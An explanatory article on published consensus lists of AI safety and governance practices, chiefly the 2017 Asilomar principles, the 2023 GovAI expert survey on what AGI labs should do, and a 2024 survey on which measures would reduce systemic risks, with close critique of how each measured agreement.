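# Published consensus lists of recommended AI safety and governance practices

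## What these lists are and how they are made

Since 2023, several groups have published lists of what companies, governments or researchers should do to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The publishers present these recommendations as the shared view of many experts, or as sensible under many views of how AI will develop. Such a publication is a consensus list, and each recommendation on it is an item. Many items concern AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks).

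Several of the lists recommend third-party audits, in which an outside body examines a powerful model before its developer releases it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that "AGI labs" should have such audits done. These labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 25 authors that the journal Science published in 2024, goes further. It recommends that regulators require developers to give external auditors on-site access from the start of model development, including a full view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further. *12 Tentative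 Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a post by a staff member of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, proposes that the United States require safety testing of the most capable models, including "some evaluation by an independent auditor meeting certain criteria".

These are the same item only in a loose sense. A company that hired a consultant to test its model for a week through the public interface could claim to have done what the survey respondents endorsed. That test might satisfy Muehlhauser's rule, depending on the criteria, but it would fall far short of what the 25 scientists want. The three sources are also not independent. Muehlhauser took part in the survey, as did Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the paper. A reader can therefore conclude little from an item's recurrence without knowing who worded it, whom the compilers consulted and what they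 counted as agreement.

### Why the lists appeared in 2023

In the months before the survey, companies had released several powerful models and built them into search engines and office software with millions of users. Some had also become more open about their goal of building AGI. Their safety and governance practices had not kept up. For instance, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced plans to commission audits, but found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

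Governments, meanwhile, needed practices they could write into rules. The White House had called in the chief executives of leading developers, the European Union was arguing over how its AI Act should treat general-purpose models, and the British government had issued a white paper on regulation. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path from practice to law in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards into statute. They meant their survey to help best practices emerge. They concede that the steps often happen in parallel. That was clearly the case in 2023, when officials were drafting rules before the industry had settled on its own practices.

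A list is a quick way to fill that gap. In April 2023, Muehlhauser published twelve intermediate goals, which are nearer aims, such as a policy, pursued in the hope of a better eventual outcome from advanced AI. About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly help. One reason he gave for publishing was that many people had been asking him for such ideas. By July, there were enough lists for someone to maintain a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*.

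### What the items ask for

Much of the vocabulary concerns what a developer does around the release of a model. *New Survey*, a summary of results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, gives the wording of all 50 statements they tested, which serve well as definitions.

In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the developer identifies, analyses and evaluates a model's risks before releasing it, including who might misuse the model, what accidents could happen, and how much harm either would do. A dangerous capability evaluation is narrower. It tests whether the model can do a particular harmful thing, such as manipulate people or help with a cyberattack, and the result feeds into the risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or further training may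 bring the capability out.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The survey statement recommends external red teams, which makes the practice similar to an audit. But "audit" refers to who does the examining and on what terms, so an auditor may well use red teaming and capability evaluations among other methods. An audit can also cover the company instead of the model. The survey had a separate statement on audits of governance structures, which drew less support.

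In staged release, which the survey calls staged deployment, a developer starts with few users and applications and widens access as it grows more confident in the model. Incident reporting covers what goes wrong after release, including near misses. Under the survey statement, developers would report incidents to state authorities and to each other. Muehlhauser, who bases his proposal partly on aviation, would let a regulator keep many of the reports confidential, because their purpose is to help people learn where the dangers are.

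These are all company practices, which a developer can adopt immediately and without anyone's permission, and so are all 50 survey statements. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas are government policies, such as licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, and rules on liability. Other lists contain research priorities, which are problems that scientists should work on and funders should fund. Bengio and colleagues include all three types.

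The same topic can fall under more than one of these types. An audit is a company practice when a developer commissions it, a government policy when a law requires it, and a research priority when nobody yet knows how to make it informative. The type matters because it determines who bears the cost. Research items probably win wide agreement more easily than a licensing regime, because a scientist who agrees that evaluation methods deserve more study doesn't commit any company to anything. But research items can also be expensive. Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

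### Four ways to make a list

In a rating survey, researchers write the items and choose the people who rate them. Schuett and colleagues drew their items from developers' existing or planned practices, the literature and talks with experts. They then invited 92 people chosen for their expertise, so the respondents were a purposive sample, not a random one. Each respondent rates each statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chooses "I don't know". The survey produces a ranking with a number for each item, which shows where support is strong or weak in more detail than any other procedure does. But respondents can't revise the statements, and their ratings don't show how they interpreted them.

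Other lists come from conferences where participants comment on a draft and can change its wording. The organisers assemble a text from existing material, circulate it, and revise it over several rounds. A passage counts as agreed if it is still there after the rounds of comment. The result is a long prose document that reflects the drafters' judgement about which objections to accommodate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was made this way. It draws on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from government institutes, companies and academics, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed and gave feedback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July 2026.

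In joint signature, people put their names to a finished or nearly finished text, as co-authors of a paper or signatories of an open letter. By signing, they agree to the whole text. The weight of the result depends heavily on who signs. The Science paper has 25 authors, including some of the best-known researchers in the field. They call it a "short consensus paper" in the abstract, where they also note a lack of consensus about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. The consensus is therefore among the 25 authors, who hope to persuade others.

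The fourth procedure is a grantmaker's judgement. People who fund AI safety work have to decide which aims to support, and some publish their conclusions. They draw on their own understanding of the situation and on ideas already in circulation (Muehlhauser says that none of his twelve is original to him), and they list an idea if they expect it to do more good than harm. This is the weakest form of agreement. Muehlhauser calls the ideas his own tentative opinions, and writes that many experts support each one and many oppose it. He also discloses that he sits on the board of Anthropic. A list like his belongs among the others because funders can act on it directly, and because the ideas were already circulating among the experts whom the other compilers consulted.

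### What "agreed" can mean

The procedures rely on three different standards of agreement. An item may count as agreed because few people object to it, because many people rate it highly, or because people have signed a text that contains it.

A survey can measure both objection and enthusiasm, and the two come apart. In Schuett and colleagues' results, no respondent disagreed that AGI labs should check the identity of customers before giving them access to powerful models. Third-party audits did meet a little disagreement. Yet audits scored 1.8 on average, on a scale from -2 to 2, and customer checks only 1.4. By the test of fewest objections customer checks win, and by the test of average rating audits win clearly. (Respondents were free to skip the statement on customer checks, which makes a clean sheet somewhat easier to get.)

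The two usual summary numbers, total agreement and mean agreement, can give different impressions of the same item. Total agreement is the share of all respondents to an item, including those who answered "I don't know", who chose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". Mean agreement is the average position on the scale, excluding "I don't know" answers. For example, if ten people rate an item and six strongly agree, two somewhat agree and two don't know, total agreement is 8/10, or 80%. Mean agreement is (6 × 2 + 2 × 1)/8 = 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. Because "I don't know" answers lower only total agreement, an obscure practice can look divisive by that measure even when its mean agreement is high.

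Comments on a draft mostly show that few people objected, or that the drafters addressed the objections well enough. A participant who didn't comment on a passage may have approved of it, thought it harmless, or never read it. A signature is stronger evidence of agreement, but it applies to the whole text. For example, readers can't tell from the Science paper whether a particular author would have settled for a quarter of the research budget instead of a third.

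The wording affects all three standards. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their statements were rated so highly partly because they were abstract, and that ratings would have been lower if each statement had specified how to carry out the practice. They see this as an advantage, because others can work out the details of a practice that already has support. That seems right, but the details determine how much a practice costs a developer, so support may fall once they are specified.

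### The Asilomar AI Principles

The best-known earlier case is a set of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, organised the conference. According to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff condensed a long list of views from existing reports into draft principles, surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and in several cases wrote rival versions of the same one. In a final survey, all attendees then rated their support for each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

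A Gizmodo press report from the time gives the same figure, saying the organisers accepted a principle only if at least 90% of attendees agreed. The report quotes Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the institute, so it is probably not an independent check, and neither account gives the number who agreed with any single principle. It is also unclear how many people took part. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the process, reports over 1,000 participants, while Gizmodo reports "dozens of experts". The smaller number fits better with an invitation-only meeting that lasted two and a half days and worked in small groups.

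Ninety per cent is a high threshold, and general wording helped to meet it. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) say, for example, that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" and that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The list does not include an outside audit before release. Aguirre told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, recalled a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values and little about what those values are. Some supporters had reservations about principles they endorsed. The computer scientist Dan Weld accepted the principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him because he thought it drew attention away from job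 losses and terrorism.

Blue and Hogan object chiefly to who took part. They argue that the process excluded the public, strengthened industry's hold on AI governance, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a central moral concern. The complaint about longtermism fits the last five principles, on superintelligence and catastrophic risk, better than those on privacy, liberty and shared prosperity. The complaint about participation is harder to answer, because the significance of 90% agreement depends on how the group was chosen. Blue and Hogan also discuss the 1975 conference that made Asilomar famous, where 140 scientists and others met to discuss recombinant DNA. Its containment rules became federal guidelines for research funding in 1976. The AI principles had no such route into practice, and Gizmodo noted that developers could ignore them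 without consequence.

More than 5,700 people have since signed the principles, though most of them cannot have voted on the wording. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the "widely-endorsed" principles in an open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the 23 principles mentions such a pause. That June, California's legislature received a resolution supporting all 23 as guiding values for AI development and policy, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies.

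## The 2023 survey of 51 experts on what AI labs should do

The Asilomar organisers published a 90% threshold but no vote counts. For their 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the number of people who chose each answer for each of the 50 statements. Readers can therefore recalculate the scores, see how much depends on those who answered "I don't know", and compare people at AGI labs with everyone else. They can also test the main finding, that the experts agreed, on average, with all 50 statements.

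### How the survey worked

Some of the statements described practices that at least one lab already followed. For example, the list included dangerous capability evaluations because OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test GPT-4 before its release for behaviours such as persuasion and long-term planning. The other statements came from labs' plans, the literature and talks with experts. Schuett and colleagues don't give a rule for deciding which practices to include.

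The researchers chose respondents in four steps. They first picked sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (think tanks and other non-profits), and a mixed group of government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then picked organisations within each sector, picked experts within each organisation, and added individual experts who worked elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and job roles, but also considered who was available and willing to take part. They counted Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs because both companies did similar research, such as training very large models.

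Of the 92 people invited to take the survey, 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The 55% response rate is high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. Twenty-five of the 51 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, with some people in more than one sector. Nobody gave government as their sector.

Respondents had to answer 30 of the 50 statements and could skip the other 20, each of which 36 to 39 people answered. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. That is not long enough to think through what a practice would involve, although the respondents knew the subject well and many had probably formed a view on audits or red teaming years earlier.

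On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the researchers invited the same experts to a one-hour online workshop on creating and implementing such practices. Twenty-one people came, and the researchers reminded them to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have rated the practices just after discussing them with each other and the researchers. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether this affected the ratings.

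### What the respondents agreed on

On average, 85.2% of those who answered a statement somewhat or strongly agreed with it. The mean score across the 50 statements was 1.39, where 1 is "somewhat agree" and 2 is "strongly agree". Only 4.5% of the 2,285 answers were disagreements. For 28 of the statements, more than half of the respondents chose "strongly agree".

Seven statements tied for the highest total agreement, at 98% (50 of 51 people). Five of them also had the highest mean agreement. The other two were that labs should monitor how people use their systems and that they should review research for potential harms before publishing it. The one person who did not agree chose "neither agree nor disagree" for pre-deployment risk assessments, "I don't know" for dangerous capability evaluations, and "strongly disagree" for red teaming. This may not have been the same person each time.

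The table lists the five statements with the highest mean agreement, then the five with the lowest. Percentages are out of everyone who answered that statement.

| Statement | Mean agreement | Total agreement | Disagreed | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 0% | 0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 0% | 2.0% |
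| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 2.0% | 0% |
| Safety restrictions on powerful models after release | 1.80 | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 0% | 0% |
| External red teaming | 1.76 | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 2.0% | 0% |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 72.5% (37 of 51) | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Notify parties whom the model will harm | 0.89 | 55.6% (20 of 36) | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 0.72 | 59.0% (23 of 39) | 15.4% | 17.9% |
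| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.64 | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% (16 of 38) | 13.2% | 15.8% |

Most of the popular practices involve examining a model before release, while most of the unpopular ones require a lab to tell somebody about a release or let competitors look at the model. "Notify other labs" is the only statement of the 50 without majority support. Schuett and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought it infeasible. They also point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they doubt was a coincidence. This is weak evidence that labs were already notifying each other, because a company can time a launch to match a rival's without the rival's help.

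The statement against large jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, from 6 of the 37 people who answered. It is one of the few that would stop a lab from releasing a product even if every test had gone well. Still, more than three times as many people agreed with it as disagreed, so its low score doesn't mean they rejected it. The statements near the bottom also got fewer answers, since four of the five lowest were optional, while everyone had to answer the top five.

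Schuett and colleagues also looked for factions among the respondents. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group people with similar answers and backgrounds, and found that four groups fitted the data best. The groups were poorly separated, so there was no clear sign of factions, such as one that wanted government involvement and another that wanted self-regulation. With only 51 people, though, the algorithm could easily have missed real factions.

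### How the scores work

The counts for "notify other labs" show how the two main scores can diverge. One person strongly disagreed, 4 somewhat disagreed, 11 chose the midpoint, 12 somewhat agreed, 4 strongly agreed and 6 didn't know. Mean agreement leaves out the last group:

(1 × -2 + 4 × -1 + 11 × 0 + 12 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 32 = 14/32 = 0.44

Total agreement counts "I don't know" answers in the denominator, so it is 16/38, or 42.1%. Without those answers it would be 16/32, or exactly half. The practice comes last on either measure, but "fewer than half of experts support it" gives a worse impression than "half of those with an opinion support it, and about a sixth oppose it".

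Support for enterprise risk management, a framework for managing all of an organisation's risks together, depends on how "I don't know" answers are counted. Thirteen of the 51 respondents (25.5%) gave that answer, the highest share for any statement. Total agreement, which includes them in the denominator, was therefore only 56.9% (29 of 51). Among the 38 people who gave a rating, 76.3% agreed. The practice had much lower total agreement than notifying a state actor, which 72.5% supported, but slightly higher mean agreement, at 1.00 against 0.90.

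Schuett and colleagues attribute the low total agreement on enterprise risk management to their own wording. The statement gave frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization as examples, and many respondents probably knew neither. A company that used the total agreement column to decide what to adopt would have ranked the practice near the bottom, mainly because respondents didn't know the term.

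Total agreement and mean scores don't show how divided the respondents were. One statement was that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe. In practice, this mostly concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Another was that labs should avoid creating hype around AGI when they release models. The two statements had similar total agreement (84.3% and 86.3%) and similar means (1.25 and 1.18), but respondents were more divided on open-sourcing, with 29 strongly agreeing and 7 disagreeing. On hype, 17 strongly agreed and 1 disagreed, and most respondents agreed only mildly.

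### Lab staff and everyone else

Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff, whom they describe as the experts closest to the technology, agreed with the statements more than others did. The overall mean was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and they describe the gaps between lab staff and the other two groups as statistically significant. This would be encouraging, since lab staff would have to carry out the practices.

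The paper's figures for the individual statements don't support it. The paper also lists each sector's mean for each of the 50 statements, and these means average about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. On these figures, academics agreed about as much as lab staff. Giving less weight to the optional statements, which fewer people answered, does not close the gap for lab staff.

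The significance test also has problems. It treats each rating as a separate observation, although a single respondent could supply up to 50 of them. The test statistic for lab staff against civil society, U = 1,106,715, is also too large to be right. U cannot exceed the product of the two groups' numbers of ratings, and 25 people and 13 people rating 50 statements each would give at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500. The researchers published their data and code but withheld respondents' sectors to protect their identities, so outsiders can't redo the comparison. It seems best to disregard the claim that lab staff were the most supportive.

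This table shows mean agreement for six individual statements, with the number of people who gave a rating in brackets.

| Statement | Lab staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 (25) | 1.91 (22) |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 (22) | 1.23 (22) |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 (23) | 1.32 (22) |
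| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 (18) | 0.25 (12) |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 (24) | 0.90 (21) |
| Have a board risk committee | 1.61 (18) | 1.08 (12) |

Lab staff were less supportive than others of pausing and of involving the state, but more supportive of scrutiny by fellow researchers and of a committee of their own board. Only two people disagreed with the statement on pausing, and the published means imply that both worked at labs. These differences could reflect a preference for oversight by colleagues over oversight by governments, although lab staff were also less supportive than others of having an internal audit team (1.12 against 1.55), which would involve no outsiders.

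None of the gaps on single statements was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing all 50 statements. Under that correction, even the largest gap would be significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. Going by the standard errors in the paper, the gaps on pausing, state notification and scrutiny by other labs are each 2.2 to 2.6 times their standard error. Such a gap would probably be significant in a study of a single statement, but among 50 statements, two or three gaps of roughly that size should appear by chance even if the groups hold identical views.

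The groups were also small. Only 12 people outside the labs rated the statement on scrutiny by other labs, so two or three different respondents could have changed the result considerably. The figures are a reason to ask more lab employees about state notification, but they don't establish that lab employees oppose it. The average of 0.90 for the state notification statement combines lukewarm ratings from lab employees, who would have to do the notifying, with fairly supportive ratings from the other group.

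Lab staff and other respondents rated the five most popular practices similarly. Third-party audits scored 1.80 among lab staff and 1.82 among everyone else, and dangerous capability evaluations scored 1.92 and 1.91.

### Statements from the labs' own practices

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators review the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy. They disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. But both evaluators had doubts about what the high agreement means.

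The second evaluator is concerned that if researchers choose statements based on labs' practices and then ask lab staff about them, the staff may simply be approving of what their employers already do. The results partly support this. Of the top five practices, labs were already doing risk assessments, capability evaluations and red teaming, and OpenAI had announced plans for audits. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, and the statements about these had means of only 1.3 to 1.4.

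Labs had probably started with the practices that nearly everyone in the field considered sensible. Outsiders rated the top practices just as highly as lab staff did, and they had little reason to do so out of loyalty. Whether labs already had a practice also didn't predict the practice's score very well. OpenAI already listed customer checks among its recommended safety practices, yet that statement had a mean score of only 1.35. Emergency response plans scored 1.65, although the researchers found no public information on whether labs had them.

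The choice of statements matters more for the overall average. The 85.2% figure describes this list of 50 practices, and a list with more demanding items would probably have produced a lower average. The evaluations therefore recommend explicit criteria for including and excluding practices, which would help, although no criterion can produce a neutral sample of everything a lab might do.

At the end of the survey, respondents could suggest practices missing from its list. Schuett and colleagues counted 50 unique suggestions, though two are nearly identical calls for realistic models of catastrophic risk. Only two suggestions, an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, came from more than one person. Under a merge-and-assist clause, a lab promises to stop competing with, and start helping, another project that is close to building AGI.

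Some of the other suggestions would take little effort, such as disclosing where training data comes from. Some would restrict labs more than almost anything in the survey. One respondent wanted labs to consider caps on the size of models, and another wanted them to keep the option of abandoning AGI for narrower products if it can't be built safely. Others wanted labs to protect whistleblowers, or to ask citizens' assemblies how much risk is acceptable. Nobody rated these 50 suggestions, so their level of support among the experts is unknown.

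One of the evaluations also objects to the paper's conclusion that the findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management. Agreement that labs should have a chief risk officer doesn't show that they lack one. But Schuett and colleagues also searched public information for such structures and found none. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but it depends on that search, which could have missed what companies do internally.

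### The people the researchers invited

*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) names the over-representation of safety-minded respondents as a main limitation. The evaluator notes that over 40% of the respondents were affiliated with AGI labs. The exact share is 49%, or 25 of the 51 respondents. The paper gives 43.9% because it divides the 25 lab staff by 57 sector answers, and several respondents chose more than one sector.

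The sample may be less varied than it looks, because the lab staff did not come evenly from the different companies. Thirty-three respondents allowed the researchers to publish their names. Twelve of them listed a lab as their affiliation, 11 at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The 18 anonymous respondents may include staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, but nobody outside the research team can tell how many. One named respondent, Robert Trager, was at GovAI itself. All respondents took part as individuals, so their answers don't commit their employers to anything.

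Schuett and colleagues write that their list of 92 experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and that those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Any such difference is less worrying for the most popular practices. If all 41 people who didn't answer had opposed third-party audits, 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54%, would still have supported the audits. Less popular practices would lose their majority under the same assumption.

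This calculation doesn't account for people who were never invited. The researchers suggest that future surveys include safety engineers, scholars who study organisations or the social effects of technology, and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These groups would not necessarily agree less. A nuclear safety engineer might think that a risk assessment before deployment is the least a company should do, and might rate enterprise risk management much higher than this sample did because the term would be familiar. Someone who considers AGI a distraction from present harms might reject the survey's whole framing. The 98% figure could describe the small community of AGI safety and governance specialists well but still be a poor guide to expert opinion more broadly.

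### Wording without dates or costs

The statements use words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "powerful", which respondents could interpret differently. They also lack dates, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now and others as meaning when AGI is close. Two respondents could therefore both strongly agree that labs should commission audits but disagree about whether any lab should do so this year.

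Both evaluators criticise this vagueness. The first says the statements mostly capture agreement in principle and do not make respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance, and asks whether people would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed product releases. The second says agreement could mean many different things, and that the paper should make this clearer when it presents the results. Schuett and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism in 2023, when they called the high agreement that abstract wording had helped produce "a feature, not a bug".

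The survey provides some evidence that agreement depends on the details of a recommendation. Fifty of 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them. Total agreement fell to 80.4%, with 7 people disagreeing, for the statement that labs should treat significant updates like new models and, in particular, repeat the risk assessment. It was 77.8% for the statement that labs should treat internal use of a model, for example to write code, like an external release and do a risk assessment first. The comparison isn't perfect because both of these statements cover somewhat more than a risk assessment, but they mainly describe what a lab would have to do if it took the first statement seriously.

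Something similar happened with deployment. Nearly everyone supported "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, with a mean of 1.80. Particular restrictions did worse:

- releasing models in stages scored 1.33;
- not open-sourcing them without showing that it is safe scored 1.25;
- offering them only through an interface that the lab controls scored 1.19, even though the statement merely said that labs should "strongly consider" it.

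Schuett and colleagues suspect that these statements scored lower because they were too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. They may be right, but the statement on safety restrictions was even more general and scored much higher. Respondents could each take "appropriate" to mean the restrictions they already favoured.

How much a practice would restrict labs probably affects its ranking too. Most statements that would limit what a lab can build or release are in the lower part. Increasing computing power only gradually had a mean of 1.16, and avoiding jumps in capability had 0.64. Pausing development is the notable exception, at 1.61, partly because the statement applies only if a lab detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Schuett and colleagues say it remains open what exactly a lab should do when it finds a dangerous capability, and whether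 labs could coordinate a pause.

Workshop participants named several obstacles that the rating scale could not capture. A lab might accept lower profits for more safety only if its competitors did the same. Practices that require labs to cooperate, such as notifying each other of releases, could violate antitrust law. A lab that records the risks it has found also creates evidence that someone could use against it in court. Because of these obstacles, a person could strongly agree that labs should follow a practice and still expect them not to.

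A better survey could ask separately whether labs should adopt a practice and what they should give up for it. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a poll on arguments that AGI will end in disaster, had much the same problem. Respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how serious its implications were, and the compilers concluded that they should have collected two scores. For audits, the second score could be the longest release delay a respondent would accept, or the amount a lab should spend. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* calls for a follow-up that takes more care over both the sample and the questions, although it still regards the 2023 survey as the most prominent work on the subject. Later surveys have asked some of the harder questions, including how effective the practices would be.

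## Later surveys on effectiveness, thresholds and priorities

The 2023 survey asked only whether labs should adopt a practice, and a person can agree that AI developers should commission audits but doubt that audits prevent much harm. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked whether 27 measures would work. Two surveys published in 2025 asked where to set the limits that trigger a company's duties, and which safety research most deserves more money. Agreement was usually lower on these questions and varied a lot with the details.

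### Effectiveness against four kinds of risk

Three of the study's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute. They wanted to inform the guidance the European Union was preparing for its AI Act, which places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These risks can spread widely through society because of what the models can do and how many people they reach. Uuk and colleagues sorted the risks into four groups: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and harmful bias and discrimination.

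The researchers collected possible measures from the literature, had 15 people rate an early list of 37 before a workshop in June 2024, and cut the list to 27. They then invited 303 experts, of whom 76 took part. Twenty-nine specialised in AI safety, and the others specialised in AI's effects on infrastructure, democracy, CBRN risks or discrimination. Only six worked in industry, whereas lab staff made up about half of the 2023 sample.

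Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of the four risks if developers of large models implemented it. They had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. The table covers 11 of the 27 measures and shows the percentage of all 76 respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed.

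| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 |
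| Intolerable risk thresholds | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 |
| Pre-registration of large training runs | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 |
| Harmlessness training | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 |
| Unlearning techniques | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 |

Support for third-party audits was 98% in 2023 but between 62% and 87% in this survey, even though respondents assumed good enforcement. The different sample may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain why the same 76 people rated audits 25 percentage points lower for democratic processes than for CBRN threats. The likely reason is that an auditor can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, while the model's effect on an election depends on who uses it and how.

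Ratings of other measures varied more by risk. Three-quarters of respondents thought that restricting a model's capabilities would reduce CBRN risks, but only a third thought it would reduce bias. Information security, which includes protecting a model's parameters from theft, shows a similar pattern. A stolen model could help someone build a weapon, but theft has little to do with whether a model treats job applicants fairly. A majority endorsed 24 of the 27 measures for CBRN threats, 23 for critical sectors, 20 for bias and only 16 for democratic processes, differences that would not appear in a survey that covered only whether each measure is good practice.

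Incident reporting came first for three of the four risks, although in 2023 it was not among the seven statements that tied for the highest total agreement. Several respondents compared it to reporting systems in aviation and stressed that companies should report near misses too. One respondent worried that recipients would get more information than they could handle.

Three measures were rated poorly almost everywhere: unlearning techniques, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model; harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests; and pre-registration, in which a developer tells the state about a large training run in advance. In 2023, the statement on registering training runs averaged about 1.1, but fewer than half of Uuk and colleagues' respondents thought registration would reduce any of the four risks. These views are compatible, because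 registration reduces risk only if the government does something useful with the information. Companies' reluctance is unlikely to explain the low rating, since only six of the 76 respondents were from industry.

The low scores for unlearning partly reflect unfamiliarity. On critical sectors, 28 of the 76 respondents agreed that unlearning would work, and 23 answered "I don't know". Excluding those 23, 53% agreed. Enterprise risk management was in a similar position in 2023.

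### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Rating each measure separately lets a respondent approve of everything. Uuk and colleagues therefore also asked respondents to choose the ten measures that together would reduce systemic risks most. This forces respondents to rank the measures, at least roughly, and to consider how they work together, since a measure that is effective alone may add little to a set that already contains a similar one.

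Incident reporting, risk assessments and audits, the top three measures in the table, each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations. That threshold is low, because each measure would have appeared in about 37% of them if everyone had picked ten of the 27 measures at random.

The choice had a clearer effect further down the list. Uuk and colleagues named eight priority measures, based on how often respondents chose a measure and how effective they rated it. Besides the leading three, these were:

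- whistleblower protections;
- governance structures focused on risk, such as a board risk committee or a chief risk officer;
- intolerable risk thresholds, which a third party sets and which halt development or deployment at once;
- filtering of a model's inputs and outputs;
- external assessment of how a company tests its models.

Respondents rated advanced access for vetted researchers higher than intolerable risk thresholds for all four risks, but it is not among the eight, so they must have chosen it less often for their combinations. Perhaps many of them thought it would add little to a set that already included audits and an outside check on testing. Thresholds, unlike audits, determine what happens after a bad result.

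### Weak points in the effectiveness survey

Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but the survey had no separate question on feasibility. "Not feasible" was one of the possible answers to the question on effectiveness, and the researchers seem to have counted everyone who didn't choose it as thinking the measure feasible. For unlearning and CBRN threats, 9% chose "not feasible", and the remaining 91% includes the 25% who chose "I don't know". It is more accurate to say that few respondents were confident that any of the measures was impossible. "Feasible" also meant only that the science was good enough, and did not cover what a measure would cost.

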